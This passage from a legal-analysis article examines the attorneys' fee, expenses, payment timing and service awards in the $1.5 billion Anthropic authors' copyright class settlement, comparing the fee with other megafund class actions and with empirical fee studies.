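The table below adds three cases that neither side used when comparing percentages: the Volkswagen "Clean Diesel" settlement, the merchants' case against Visa and Mastercard over interchange (the fee a shop's bank pays on each card purchase), and *Rodriguez v. Google*, one of the newest large fee rulings. In *Rodriguez*, a jury awarded $425 million to a class of 98 million people who said Google collected data from their apps after they had switched the collection off. A California blog on legal fees reported the fee ruling in *Class Counsel Awarded About $146.8 Million In Attorney’s Fees In Privacy Action*.

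| Case | Fund | Fee | Share of the fund | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen "Clean Diesel" (2017) | $10.03 billion | $167 million | 1.7% | about 2.6 |
| Visa-Mastercard interchange (2019) | about $5.6 billion | $523 million | 9.3% | about 2.5 |
| Blue Cross Blue Shield (2022) | $2.67 billion | $667 million | 25% | – |
| College Athlete NIL (2025) | $1.976 billion | $395.2 million | 20% | 3.3 or 3.4 |
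| Household International (2016) | $1.575 billion | about $389 million | 24.7% | – |
| Syngenta (2018) | about $1.5 billion | about $500 million | 33% | – |
| Anthropic, requested | $1.5 billion | $187.5 million | 12.5% | 6.92 |
| Anthropic, awarded (2026) | $1.5 billion | $101.6 million | 6.8% | 3.75 |
| TFT-LCD (2013) | $1.08 billion | about $309 million | 28.6% | – |
| Facebook privacy (2023) | $725 million | $181.25 million | 25% | 1.99 |
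| Rodriguez v. Google | $425 million (verdict) | $146.8 million | 34.5% | 2.59 |
| High-Tech Employee (2015) | $415 million | $40.0 million | 9.6% | 2.2 |

The dashes mark four cases that class counsel cited without giving a multiplier. The percentages for those cases come from class counsel, who were arguing for their own fee. The Blue Cross percentage seems to include the lawyers' expenses, so the fee alone was probably a little lower.

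The Anthropic award has the second-lowest percentage in the table, above only Volkswagen's, but the highest multiplier among the awards for which the table gives one.

The July order gives the Facebook fund as $750 million, but the correct figure is $725 million. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California awarded $181,250,000 in his *Order Awarding Attorneys’ Fees, Expenses, and Service Awards* (2023) and described it as 25 percent of a $725 million fund. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Feldman v. Facebook, Inc* (2025), which upheld the fee, used the same figure for the fund. A quarter of $750 million would have been $187.5 million, which is coincidentally the amount class counsel wanted from the Anthropic fund. The error does not affect Martínez-Olguín's argument, because she was relying on the multiplier.

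For *High-Tech*, she gave 9.8 percent and a multiplier of 2.5. Judge Lucy Koh awarded the lead firms $40,043,932.50, which is 9.6 percent of the fund and exactly 2.2 times the lodestar Koh calculated in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions for Attorney's Fees* (2015). The 2.5 multiplier appears to include another $5 million that the firms had received from earlier settlements with Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit. The 9.8 percent probably includes a small separate award to the lawyers for Michael Devine, a plaintiff who had opposed an earlier version of the settlement.

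The Visa-Mastercard case produced two settlements. In January 2014 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York (2014) considered the lawyers' request for 10 percent of the first, a fee they had initially put at $720 million. An appeals court later threw out that settlement, so the table uses the fee from its replacement. Volkswagen is also an imperfect comparison, because the company paid the lawyers separately and a lower fee would not have given car owners more money.

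### How the choice of measure changes the answer

If Martínez-Olguín had copied the fee in one of these cases, the result would have depended much more on whether she copied the percentage or the multiplier than on which case she chose.

| Case copied | Anthropic fee at the same percentage | Anthropic fee at the same multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| College Athlete NIL | $300 million | $89 million to $92 million |
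| Facebook privacy | $375 million | $54 million |
| Rodriguez v. Google | $518 million | $70 million |
| High-Tech Employee | $145 million | $60 million |

Class counsel in the Anthropic case would have received about $25 million at the percentage used in the Volkswagen settlement, which is less than their time was worth at normal rates.

The two columns differ so much because lawyers in the other cases worked far more for each dollar they recovered. If the multiplier of 3.3 or 3.4 in the college athletes' case refers to the $395.2 million fee, the lodestar was between $116 million and $120 million, more than four times class counsel's $27.1 million. A 20 percent fee paid the lawyers in that case a little over three times their normal rates, but would have paid class counsel more than 11 times theirs.

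The lawyers in the Facebook case had worked 149,929 hours by the end of May 2023, over four times the total for class counsel in the Anthropic case, and won a fund less than half as large. They recovered about $4,800 per hour worked, compared with roughly $43,600 for the authors' class counsel.

Chhabria allowed 25 percent in the privacy case partly because the multiplier was low, but he wrote that this benchmark would often be too high for a massive settlement. As an example, he cited a facial-recognition case against Facebook, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Final Approval, Attorneys’ Fees and Costs, and Incentive Awards* (2021) awarded the lawyers 15 percent of a $650 million settlement. He also found that the privacy fund resulted more from the lawyers' efforts than from the size of the class, a finding class counsel wanted from Martínez-Olguín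 and didn't get. The privacy case therefore gives some support to both sides, but on the multiplier it is firmly against class counsel.

Neither measure is as solid as it looks in a table, because both depend on what the court or the lawyers decided to count. In the college athletes' case, Judge Claudia Wilken granted the whole request in July 2025. Legal Newsline listed its parts:

- $395.2 million, or 20 percent of the main fund
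- $60 million, or 10 percent of a second fund
- $20 million for changes to the rules of college sports
- the right to apply every year for a percentage of what schools pay their athletes

The first three add up to $475.2 million, or 18.3 percent of the cash in the settlement. The lawyers also estimated that they might collect another $250 million in later years. An Associated Press story in Newsday calculated that their entire request was 3.2 percent of the cash plus an estimated $20 billion of future benefits to athletes. Legal Newsline put the future fees at about $237 million, left out the future benefits, and got roughly 25 percent. Either percentage is defensible, depending on whether the future benefits are counted.

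A similar problem affects multipliers. In *High-Tech*, Lieff Cabraser first reported a lodestar of $14.3 million that left out a firm whose timekeeping it distrusted. That firm put the total at $20.6 million. After Koh ordered them to review the disputed billing records together, they agreed on $18.2 million. The same $81.1 million fee request had a multiplier of 5.7, 3.9 or 4.5, depending on which lodestar she accepted.

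The July order's comparison with Facebook has a similar flaw. Chhabria's multiplier of 1.99 covers only work the lawyers had already done, and he noted that future hours would lower it. Class counsel's 6.92 and the judge's 3.75 both include thousands of hours of future work. The award was about 4.6 times the lodestar of roughly $22 million that class counsel reported for completed work at the May hearing. Measured the same way, the Anthropic award was more generous compared with Facebook than it appears in the order. Including future work is legitimate, and the Ninth Circuit allowed it in the Volkswagen case, but a judge should treat it the same way on both sides of a comparison.

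Comparing the fees by hourly pay gives yet another result. The lawyers in *Rodriguez v. Google* worked 49,670 hours and earned about $2,960 an hour, almost the same as the $2,950 that Martínez-Olguín awarded class counsel in the Anthropic case. Their multiplier was much lower, 2.59 instead of 3.75, because their normal rates averaged $1,143 an hour while class counsel's averaged $788. They had also taken their case through a trial, which class counsel had not. The *Rodriguez* fee is therefore some evidence that the Anthropic award was not too low.

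### The high multipliers that class counsel cited

Class counsel argued that 6.92 was within the range that courts have approved for megafunds. They had four examples:

- *Stop & Shop* (2005), an antitrust case with a $100 million fund and a multiplier of 15.6
- *Rite Aid* (2001), a securities case with a $193 million fund and a multiplier as high as 8.5
- *First Databank* (2009), about drug prices, with a $350 million fund and a multiplier of 8.3
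- *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo* (2015), about bank overdraft charges, with a $203 million fund and a multiplier of 5.5

The term "megafund" covers all of these settlements, but the Anthropic fund is more than four times as large as the largest of the others and 15 times as large as the smallest. The entire *Stop & Shop* settlement was smaller than the fee Martínez-Olguín awarded to class counsel.

The difference in size affects how much money a multiplier adds. In *Stop & Shop*, a 20 percent fee of $20 million at a multiplier of 15.6 implies a lodestar of about $1.3 million, so the lawyers received a premium of less than $19 million over their normal rates. In *First Databank*, the same calculation gives a premium of about $62 million. Class counsel in the Anthropic case had a lower multiplier than either, 6.92, but their request included a premium of $160 million.

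Small cases are still useful comparisons, because the multiplier that lawyers need to break even depends on their chance of winning, not on the size of the fund. The judge in *First Databank* mentioned a fight over class certification, and class counsel in the Anthropic case had faced one too. A court that thought the Anthropic suit was as risky as *First Databank* would have had reason to consider a similar multiplier.

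The more serious problem is how class counsel chose their examples. Courts have decided many hundreds of fee requests, so the four or five highest multipliers don't show what is normal. Koh had criticized the same technique in *High-Tech*, where Lieff Cabraser was one of the firms requesting fees. The lawyers there listed seven cases with multipliers between 6.0 and 19.6, and *First Databank* was on that list too. Koh pointed out that only one of the seven settlements was as large as the $415 million before her, and that three were smaller than the fee the lawyers were requesting. She accepted that some megafund cases had high multipliers but wrote that this was "far from the norm."

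The only larger case on the 2015 list was *Cardinal Health* (2007), in which a federal judge in Ohio awarded 18 percent of a $600 million settlement at a multiplier of 6. It would have helped class counsel more than any of the three cases from Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, because both its percentage and its multiplier come close to supporting the request, but class counsel did not cite it in their March brief. It is only one case, from another part of the country, and its fund was less than half the size of the Anthropic settlement.

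In *Gutierrez*, Alsup refused to give the lawyers 25 percent, which he thought would be a windfall, and based the fee on their hours instead. Their full request would have reduced the average customer's recovery from about $179 to $134. He chose a multiplier of 5.5, which he described as within the range for megafunds. The decision supports a high multiplier for lawyers who have earned one, but also the method Martínez-Olguín used to cut the Anthropic fee.

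*Gutierrez* also makes the judge's claim about the "range" in the Ninth Circuit look too strong. She called the request far outside the range after comparing it with two multipliers, 1.99 and 2.5, but two low examples are no better evidence of a range than four high ones. The 5.5 multiplier in *Gutierrez*, a case from her own court, appears three pages later in the order, and the request exceeded it by much less.

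### The cases that class counsel tried to distinguish

Class counsel also had to address *Zoom Securities* (2025), which hurt their fee request. They responded that the lawyers in that case had worked few hours, taken no depositions, filed no motion for class certification, faced no motion for summary judgment and prepared no expert reports. Class counsel quoted the judge's remark about a "relatively easy path to settlement" and argued that the contrast made their own request look reasonable.

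The contrast shows that class counsel deserved more than the *Zoom* lawyers, but not how much more. Class counsel's additional work is already counted in their lodestar. To justify multiplying that lodestar by 6.92, they needed to show unusual risk or an unusual result, and the comparison with *Zoom* provides little evidence of either.

Class counsel gave two responses to the comparison with *High-Tech*. They first argued that its lawyers started with a much easier case because it followed a Justice Department investigation. This is a good distinction, since the government had obtained consent judgments from the companies before the employees sued, and class counsel in the Anthropic case had no such help. They also argued that Koh had taken into account the $5 million that the *High-Tech* lawyers had already received. This explains very little of the difference, since adding the $5 million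 to the award raises the multiplier from 2.2 to about 2.5, still well below 6.92.

The *High-Tech* lawyers had also done a great deal of work that class counsel had not. They worked for more than four years, took 93 depositions, went through two rounds of class certification and defeated five motions for summary judgment. After Koh rejected their first settlement, for $324.5 million, they reached another for $415 million. They requested $81.1 million in fees both times, which was 25 percent of the first settlement and 19.5 percent of the second.

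The fund in *College Athlete NIL*, class counsel's preferred comparison, is the right size, but the lawyers' work was very different and the result is not final. Hagens Berman, one of the lead firms in that case, reported in late 2026 that the Ninth Circuit had not yet heard an appeal against the settlement and that athletes were still waiting for their money. If the appeal overturns the settlement, the lawyers will probably lose their fee.

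### What studies of fee awards have found

Judges can also compare the fee with averages, which avoids relying on hand-picked cases. Fitzpatrick, the Vanderbilt professor whose opinion class counsel filed, tried to collect every class settlement that federal judges approved in 2006 and 2007, and found 688, worth about $33 billion. The average fee under the percentage method was close to 25 percent, but lawyers received only about 15 percent of all the money because judges tended to award lower percentages of larger funds. In settlements above $1 billion, the mean fee was 13.7 percent and the median was 9.5 percent.

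Theodore Eisenberg and Geoffrey Miller, also law professors, studied 689 settlements from 1993 to 2008 with available court opinions. They found that the size of the recovery was by far the best predictor of the fee, whichever method the court said it had used. In the largest tenth of their cases, with recoveries above $175.5 million, the mean fee was 12 percent, the median fee was about 10 percent, and the mean multiplier was about 3.2.

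With Roy Germano, they later examined 458 settlements from 2009 to 2013. The mean fee for the largest tenth was about 22 percent, and the mean multiplier was about 2.7. That percentage is nearly double the one for the top group in the earlier study, but the two groups are not directly comparable. The newer group began at $67.5 million, so it included many funds that would have been too small for the earlier one.

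These averages support different fees in the Anthropic case, so they don't resolve the disagreement there. Class counsel's request for 12.5 percent was ordinary for a fund above $1 billion, and the 6.8 percent they received was low. But the average multiplier of 3.2 would have produced a fee of about $87 million, less than the judge awarded. A fee in a large case can match both averages when the lawyers worked a typical number of hours. Class counsel worked fewer hours than the lawyers in any of the nine billion-dollar cases Rubenstein had examined, so no fee could match both.

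In newer, narrower research, Christine Bartholomew, a law professor in Buffalo, collected about 1,300 antitrust settlements from 2005 to 2022. She told the Associated Press that the college athletes' lawyers had arguably asked for slightly too little. Her comment supports class counsel's argument on percentages, but antitrust cases often take many years and require a lot of expensive economic evidence, so the same percentage may mean a lower multiplier in those cases.

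### Why past awards can be a poor guide

Past fee awards influence later ones. In the earlier college athletes' case about scholarships, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed "awards in similar cases" among its reasons for moving away from the 25 percent benchmark. A judge who follows past awards adds another award near the average, which the next judge may cite along with the earlier ones. The average can therefore remain stable for decades even if no one has shown that it is the right price for the work.

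Martínez-Olguín took her multiplier range of 1 to 4 from a 2021 decision in a Wells Fargo case, which had taken it from the survey in *Vizcaino*. The fees in that survey date from 1996 to 2001 and came from funds of $50 million to $200 million, about as small as those in *Stop & Shop*, *Rite Aid* and *Gutierrez*. If class counsel's examples were too small to compare with the Anthropic settlement, so were the settlements behind the judge's range. Her range did at least come from a survey, whereas class counsel had picked their cases for their high multipliers.

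Averages also tend to reflect what lawyers ask for, because so few requests are contested. Eisenberg and Miller found that judges granted the full request more than 70 percent of the time. Wilken did the same in the college athletes' case, approving every part of a request that could eventually be worth over $700 million.

Judges may award less than lawyers request when someone contests the fee. In *In re Foreign Exchange Benchmark Rates Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a case about the rigging of currency rates in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the lawyers asked for 16.51 percent of a $2.31 billion fund, or $381 million. Two class members called this "grossly excessive" and proposed no more than 8 percent. The judge awarded 13 percent, about $81 million less than the request. The Anthropic case differs from most of the cases in the averages because the defendant,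 several authors and a retiring judge all criticized the fee.

The experts who interpret this data usually work for one side. Fitzpatrick and Rubenstein both gave opinions supporting the lawyers' fee requests in *High-Tech*, the Facebook case and the Anthropic case. Chhabria relied on their research for the normal range of percentages, hours and multipliers, though he said he had used his own judgment. Their data may be sound, and Koh accepted Rubenstein's comparison of hours while rejecting the fee. But ordinary class members almost never have their own expert to point out cases the lawyers left out.

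A judge could correct for much of this by requiring the same information about every case the lawyers cite: the fund, the fee, the lodestar and whether it includes future work, and how far the case had gone before it settled. For Household, Syngenta, Blue Cross and *TFT-LCD*, class counsel supplied only the fund and the percentage. The multipliers in those four cases may have been 2 or 7, and without knowing which, Martínez-Olguín could not tell whether the cases supported the request.

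In a 1994 securities case over the Washington Public Power Supply System, the Ninth Circuit warned about relying on percentages alone. The lawyers had asked for 13.6 percent of a $687 million fund, close to class counsel's 12.5 percent in the Anthropic case. The trial judge thought they could just as easily have asked for 3.6 percent or 36.1 percent, and the Ninth Circuit upheld his decision to use their hours instead. In 2025 the court upheld a fee of 25 percent of the larger Facebook fund. It said its job was to decide whether the fee was reasonable in all the circumstances, not whether the trial judge should have chosen a different percentage. An appeals court's approval therefore shows only that the fee was permissible in that case, and a much lower one might have been permissible too.

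## Expenses, the cost reserve and the timing of payment

After setting the fee, Martínez-Olguín allowed two much smaller amounts from the settlement fund: $2,635,197 for expenses that class counsel had already paid and a reserve of $18.22 million for future ones. She also withheld a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for how the class received its money. This delay affects how hard the lawyers will work to get authors their money.

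### What lawyers can charge to the fund

Lawyers can recover costs they would normally bill to a paying client. In her July order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge allowed all the expenses class counsel had requested except the $340,000 from non-appointed firms. The approved expenses covered experts, discovery, mediation, legal research, filing fees, document hosting, copying and mailing. She relied on class counsel's breakdown by category and found that the objectors had not explained why any expense was unreasonable.

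The fund repays expenses without a multiplier. When the fee depends on hours, this gives lawyers a reason to do work themselves that an outside company could do more cheaply. At a multiplier of 3.75, $1,000 of class counsel's own time brings them $3,750, while a $1,000 bill from a document-review company brings them only their $1,000 back. A percentage fee gives lawyers a reason to send work out, because extra hours don't raise the fee and the class pays the outside bills. There is no sign that class counsel acted on either incentive. Their expenses were about a tenth of their lodestar, or less than $6 for each claimed work.

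### The cost reserve

Lawyers are reimbursed for money they have already spent, so a judge can check the bills. A cost reserve sets aside money for future bills, which lets the administrator start paying class members before the full cost of the claims process is known. The risk is that nobody will look closely at spending from the reserve once the judge has approved the total.

About $15 million of the $18.22 million is for JND Legal Administration, which agreed to provide notice, administration and distribution for roughly that price, according to *Anthropic motion for final approval* (2026). The other $3.2 million is for the remaining costs of finishing the settlement, including the fees of Theodore Cheng, the special master who decides disputes between people claiming the same book. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), administration expenses also include the escrow agent's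 fees and any tax on the interest the fund earns.

The judge found these costs reasonable and cited a settlement over a data breach at the health insurer Anthem, in which administration cost $23 million, or 20 percent of a $115 million fund. JND's price is 1 percent of the Anthropic fund, but percentages are no more reliable for administration than for fees, because the cost of sending notices and payments depends mostly on how many people receive them. JND's price is about $25 for each of the 594,945 potential class members who were sent a notice. The judge did not compare that figure with the cost per person in other cases.

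She did deal with the danger of unchecked spending, which she had raised at the May hearing. The settlement agreement required only that class counsel and Anthropic approve payments to the administrator. Her order forbids any payment from the reserve without her prior approval, and each request must include:

- a detailed breakdown of the costs
- the reason for them
- a statement that they were reasonable, supported by comparisons with other cases

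The order refers to costs that "have been incurred," so the reserve will work much like reimbursement. Someone must first do the work or pay the bill, and then the judge decides whether the fund will cover it. Class counsel have said they will file a separate motion for this. The whole reserve comes out of the first distribution to class members, reducing it by about $41 per claimed work, and anything left over goes back to them later.

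### The 10 percent holdback

The judge is withholding 10 percent of the fee, or $10,156,111, until the two sides file a post-distribution accounting. Class counsel had agreed to this. The accounting is due 21 days after the administrator has substantially finished paying the class. It must describe any significant or recurring complaints from class members since July and explain how the lawyers and the administrator resolved them. Without the holdback, the lawyers would have little financial reason to chase uncashed checks or help co-authors settle a disagreement.

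The judge can also reduce the fee by up to this $10.2 million if class counsel's final lodestar falls short of their projection. At a multiplier of 3.75, that is enough to correct for a shortfall of about $2.7 million. In mid-March, class counsel still had about 6,750 projected hours to work, worth roughly $4.5 million. If they had stopped then, a full correction would have reduced the fee by about $17 million, more than the order allows. A shortfall that large was never likely at the pace they had been working.

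### When the lawyers receive their fee

Under the settlement agreement, class counsel receive their fee in proportion to what Anthropic has paid. This protects the class, which would bear all of the loss if counsel instead took their whole fee from the first of Anthropic's four installments and the company then ran out of money. By August Anthropic had paid 70 percent of the $1.5 billion, which entitled class counsel to 70 percent of their fee.

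The money can sit in the fund for months while the administrator sorts out claims. Under the agreement, class counsel receive each part of their fee within ten business days of Anthropic's payment. Anthropic made its third payment on 19 August, so class counsel could have collected about $64 million by 2 September, nearly 12 weeks before the first payments to authors, and would then have had less reason to hurry.

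Alsup had obtained a better promise from class counsel, who committed to taking their fee in step with the money paid out to class members, not the money paid in. He recorded the commitment in his October 2025 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, writing that they would not get paid "apart from or before the class."

The promise conflicts with the agreement, and Martínez-Olguín did not say which one controls. She called the agreement's timing reasonable, quoted the clause that ties the fee to Anthropic's payments, and cited Alsup's account of the promise as if the two were consistent. Class counsel appear to have planned to keep the promise anyway. In September, they told the court they would take about $63.98 million from the first distribution and leave another $7.11 million in the holdback.

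The lawyers still calculated their share from what Anthropic had paid in, not from what class members would receive. Owners who disagree about how to divide a book's payment get nothing until they resolve the dispute, but these disputes don't reduce the lawyers' first payment. If a fifth of the works were in dispute, the class would receive about 56 percent of its money in the first round, while the lawyers would receive 63 percent of theirs, even after the holdback. Under a strict reading of the promise, the lawyers would have had to wait for the disputed works too.

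### What is left for each book

The deductions come to $122,461,308, or 8.2 percent of the $1.5 billion. The table divides each amount by the final count of 449,731 claimed works and leaves out interest.

| Item | Amount | Per claimed work |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 | $3,335.33 |
| Lawyers' fee | $101,561,111 | $225.83 |
| Cost reserve | $18,220,000 | $40.51 |
| Past expenses | $2,635,197 | $5.86 |
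| Service awards | $45,000 | $0.10 |
| Left for the class | $1,377,538,692 | $3,063.03 |

Courtney Milan, the novelist who follows the case, did this calculation in July, and Writer Beware published it. She used the 440,490 works that owners had claimed by April 2026, which gave about $3,127 per work. On that count, cutting the fee from $187.5 million to $101.6 million added about $195 per work. Another 9,241 works then turned out to have valid claims, which lowered the payment for each of the other works by about $64, a third of the gain from the fee cut.

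Class counsel calculated a first payment of $2,203.56 per work. They expected the fund to hold about $1.083 billion by mid-November, including $33 million of interest. They subtracted 70 percent of the fee and all other deductions, which left about $991 million for the class. An author who splits the payment evenly with a publisher gets about $1,102.

*Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) estimated that the second payment would be around $930. That looks right, because Anthropic's last $450 million, minus the remaining 30 percent of the fee, comes to about $933 per work. The two payments would total about $3,136, plus interest on the last installment and any unspent reserve. Class counsel's request would have given them an eighth of that interest, but the judge awarded the fee as a fixed sum, so they get none.

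### Why the appeals did not stop the payments

The administrator cannot pay class members until the settlement's effective date, which is normally one business day after the deadline for appeals. An appeal postpones that date until the courts have finished with the case, which can take years, but the agreement exempts appeals that concern only fees or service awards.

The exception makes sense because a fee appeal cannot undo the settlement. Whatever the Ninth Circuit decides about the excluded firms, Anthropic still owes $1.5 billion and class members still give up their claims. If the court reduces their fee, class counsel must return the difference with interest within ten business days. The excluded firms could also win money at the class's expense, but class counsel told the court that the last $450 million would more than cover any such award. The $75 million the firms wanted in December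 2025 would come to about $167 per claimed work, far less than the second payment. The appeal deadline was 19 August, so the settlement took effect on 20 August.

Appeals against a whole settlement can be much more disruptive. Five class members appealed the $600 million settlement over the train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. The trial judge ordered them to post an $850,000 bond, including $825,000 for the administrative cost of delaying payments, according to Inside Class Actions' *High Price of Dissent* (2025). A federal appeals court upheld the bond.

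It briefly looked as if one class member might delay the Anthropic payments too. Stacy Werner, the lawyer and author who had objected to the expenses, mailed the court a request to appeal or to join the existing appeals. Writer Beware reported that it was filed on 31 August and challenged the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the fees. Because it challenged more than the fees, a valid appeal could have delayed payment to the whole class.

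The envelope was postmarked 25 August, six days after the deadline. Writer Beware still thought the appeal might count, because a notice on the docket told Werner to file it again in the proper form. Class counsel replied that the document was not a notice of appeal and that any notice Werner filed later would be too late. Class counsel had the stronger argument. A judge can extend the deadline for someone who asks within 30 days of missing it, but Werner would have needed to show a good excuse. It is unclear what the court did with the request, but it did not stop the payments.

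### The first payments and Anthropic's share listing

The agreement called for payment within 28 days of the effective date, or about 17 September, but allowed class counsel to choose a later date. They chose mid-November so that claimants could first check how each book's payment would be divided. In October they and Anthropic moved the expected date to the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors (2026), a website that tracks AI copyright cases. Interest on the fund partly offset the cost of waiting. Class counsel expected the fund to grow by about $8 million, or $18 per work, between early September and mid-November.

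The first round of payments covered only books whose claimants had all agreed on the split and supplied their payment details (Hershberger, *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*, 2026). On 13 November the administrator notified owners of the works it was about to pay for, and they had a week to dispute the split. The Authors Guild urged authors to check their claims by that deadline (*Important Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). Disputed books move to a later round. If the owners still cannot agree, Cheng decides, and nobody can appeal his decision.

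Payments seem to have started on schedule. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 28 November that money was reaching authors that week. It gives the amount as $2,203.56 per work, the same figure class counsel had estimated in September, so it is better evidence that payments began than of the exact amount. It also puts nearly 450,000 works in the first round, but that is the number of all claimed works, including disputed ones.

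Authors will probably not have to wait until September 2027 for the rest. Anthropic must pay its last installment within 30 days of closing an initial public offering that raises at least $10 billion for the company. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and sold about 956 million of them itself, for some $79 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The underwriters then bought more, raising the company's proceeds to about $91.6 billion before costs, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin tamamlandığını bildirdi* (2026). Anthropic (2026) said in a second announcement that the offering had closed on 20 November. The last $450 million is therefore due by 20 December 2026, nine months early. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) also concluded that the listing had triggered the 30-day deadline.

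A similar clause seems to have brought the third installment forward. Anthropic had until 25 September 2026 to pay it, but if the company first raised at least $5 billion by selling preferred stock, the money was due within 30 days of final approval. Anthropic announced a $65 billion funding round in May and paid on 19 August, 30 days after the judge's order.

In early December Anthropic still had about two weeks to make the last payment. If it misses the deadline, it has a 30-day grace period before it owes interest at 9 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate. Authors can expect the rest of their money after that payment arrives, according to the administrator's website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

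## Deciding what lead plaintiffs should receive

Martínez-Olguín awarded each lead plaintiff $15,000 instead of the $50,000 requested. This was the smallest request in the case, and she cut it by the largest proportion, 70 percent, compared with 46 percent for the lawyers' fee. The cut saved the class only $105,000. But service awards raise a more basic legal question than fees do, because some judges think these awards are unlawful at any size.

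### Why courts pay service awards

A class action needs at least one person willing to put their name to it, hand over documents and answer the defendant's questions under oath. The other class members do none of this and receive the same payment for their claims. An author with one book on the Works List who splits the money evenly with a publisher will get about $1,570 from the Anthropic settlement. For 200 hours of work, that is less than $8 an hour. Most authors would do better to wait for somebody else to sue, but nobody would bring the case if they all waited.

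Service awards are a way around this problem. In her July order, Judge Martínez-Olguín quoted three reasons the Ninth Circuit gave for them in *Rodriguez v. West Publishing* (2009), an antitrust case about bar exam courses. The awards pay lead plaintiffs for work they did for the class, make up for any financial or reputational risk, and recognize their willingness to act as a "private attorney general," meaning someone who enforces the law by suing when the government has not.

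Service awards are usually modest. Eisenberg and Miller, the law professors who studied fee awards, also found service awards in about 28 percent of class settlements from 1993 to 2002. The awards averaged roughly $16,000 per lead plaintiff, with a median of less than $4,400.

### The Supreme Court decisions of the 1880s

The legal objection comes from *Trustees v. Greenough* (1882), the same decision that allows lawyers to be paid from a common fund. Francis Vose held bonds backed by a trust that owned millions of acres in Florida. He sued because the trustees were selling the land for very little, and after years of litigation he had saved much of it for all the bondholders.

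The Supreme Court let Vose recover his lawyers' fees and other costs of the lawsuit from the trust. It refused him $2,500 a year for ten years of his own time and about $15,000 for train fares and hotel bills. The justices worried that if creditors could expect a salary and expenses, people with a small stake would be tempted to meddle in the management of valuable property.

Three years later, in *Central Railroad & Banking Co. v. Pettus* (1885), the Court let lawyers claim a fee directly from property that their lawsuit had secured for a group of railroad creditors. It also explained that in *Greenough* it had rejected Vose's claim to be paid for his personal services as "unsupported by reason or authority."

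The first reason in *Rodriguez*, payment for work done on behalf of others, is awkward for modern courts because it is very close to what Vose asked for and did not get.

### The Eleventh Circuit's ban

For decades, few judges noticed the problem. In *Johnson v. NPAS Solutions* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit struck down a $6,000 award to Charles Johnson, the lead plaintiff in a $1.4 million settlement over automated phone calls. Two of the three judges thought the award was part salary and part bounty, and that *Greenough* and *Pettus* prohibited both. They accepted that such awards were common, but attributed this to inattention. Rule 23 does not mention service awards, so they thought it did not override the older cases.

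The full Eleventh Circuit declined to rehear the case in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in 2023. The original decision binds federal trial judges in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. If Bartz, Graeber and Johnson had sued Anthropic in Miami, the judge could not have paid them anything from the fund for their work.

Other appeals courts have refused to follow the Eleventh Circuit's ban on service awards. In *Murray v. Grocery Delivery E-Services* (2022), the First Circuit instead followed the many courts that had allowed awards over several decades. The Seventh Circuit rejected the ban in *Scott v. Dart* (2024). In *In re Apple Inc. Device Performance Litigation* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered the argument from *Greenough* and held that service awards are lawful if they are reasonable. That decision bound Martínez-Olguín, who did not discuss the issue.

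The Second Circuit allows awards more reluctantly. In 2023 it reviewed $900,000 in awards to eight lead plaintiffs in the merchants' case against Visa and Mastercard. It wrote that the Supreme Court's decisions likely prohibit service awards, but that its own earlier rulings required it to allow them. It also told the trial judge to remove any payment for time the lead plaintiffs spent lobbying for changes in the law.

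The newest appellate decision came from the Federal Circuit, which hears certain claims against the government. Three nonprofit organizations had sued over the fees that federal courts charge for access to their records, and the case settled for $125 million. The trial judge awarded each organization $10,000. Eric Isaacson, a lawyer and class member, appealed and argued that Supreme Court precedent forbids such awards. Freeman (2026) rejected his appeal in *National Veterans Legal Services Program v. United States* on 20 March 2026. The American Antitrust Institute's *Spring 2026 Class Action Issues Update* (2026) lists the decision under service awards.

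The Eleventh Circuit is nearly alone, but its reading of *Greenough* is hard to dismiss, because the Supreme Court refused to pay Vose for his time and has never withdrawn that part of the decision. The best reply is that the Court was worried about meddling by people who, like Vose, had appointed themselves. That danger is much smaller today, because a lead plaintiff needs a judge's approval to represent the class, owes duties to the other members and cannot settle their claims without the court's permission. The Eleventh Circuit's reading also fits poorly with a 1995 statute that limits lead plaintiffs in securities class actions to their ordinary share plus reasonable costs, including lost wages. Congress would have had little reason to set that limit if the Supreme Court had already banned service awards in every kind of case.

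### The proposal to change Rule 23

An amendment to Rule 23 could end the disagreement without a Supreme Court decision. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2025), which recommends changes to the rules for federal civil cases, put service awards on the agenda for its October 2025 meeting. The National Law Review noted that the committee had no draft wording to consider.

In February 2026, the Committee to Support the Antitrust Laws (COSAL), an advocacy group, asked for a rule explicitly permitting reasonable awards in its *Comments Regarding Whether to Amend the Federal Rules* (2026). COSAL says that every circuit except the Eleventh allows them, which is a fair count of the results but leaves out the Second Circuit's doubts. Two lawyers at Berger Montague drafted the comments. The firm brings class actions, so it needs people who are willing to be lead plaintiffs.

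The committee met again on 14 April 2026 and does not seem eager to proceed. Law360's *Judiciary Panel Backs Legal Finance Project, Subpoena Rules* reported that it had declined to pursue an overhaul of the class-action rule. The committee's chair, Vance (2026), was less definite, writing in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* on 6 May that service awards and two other possible changes to Rule 23 "remain under study." She added that members were concerned about the size of such a project and how many other proposals it might attract. Her account is the official one, so the idea has probably stalled but not been abandoned. New federal rules usually take effect more than two years after a draft is published, and no draft of this one has been published yet.

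### How an award can divide a lead plaintiff's loyalty

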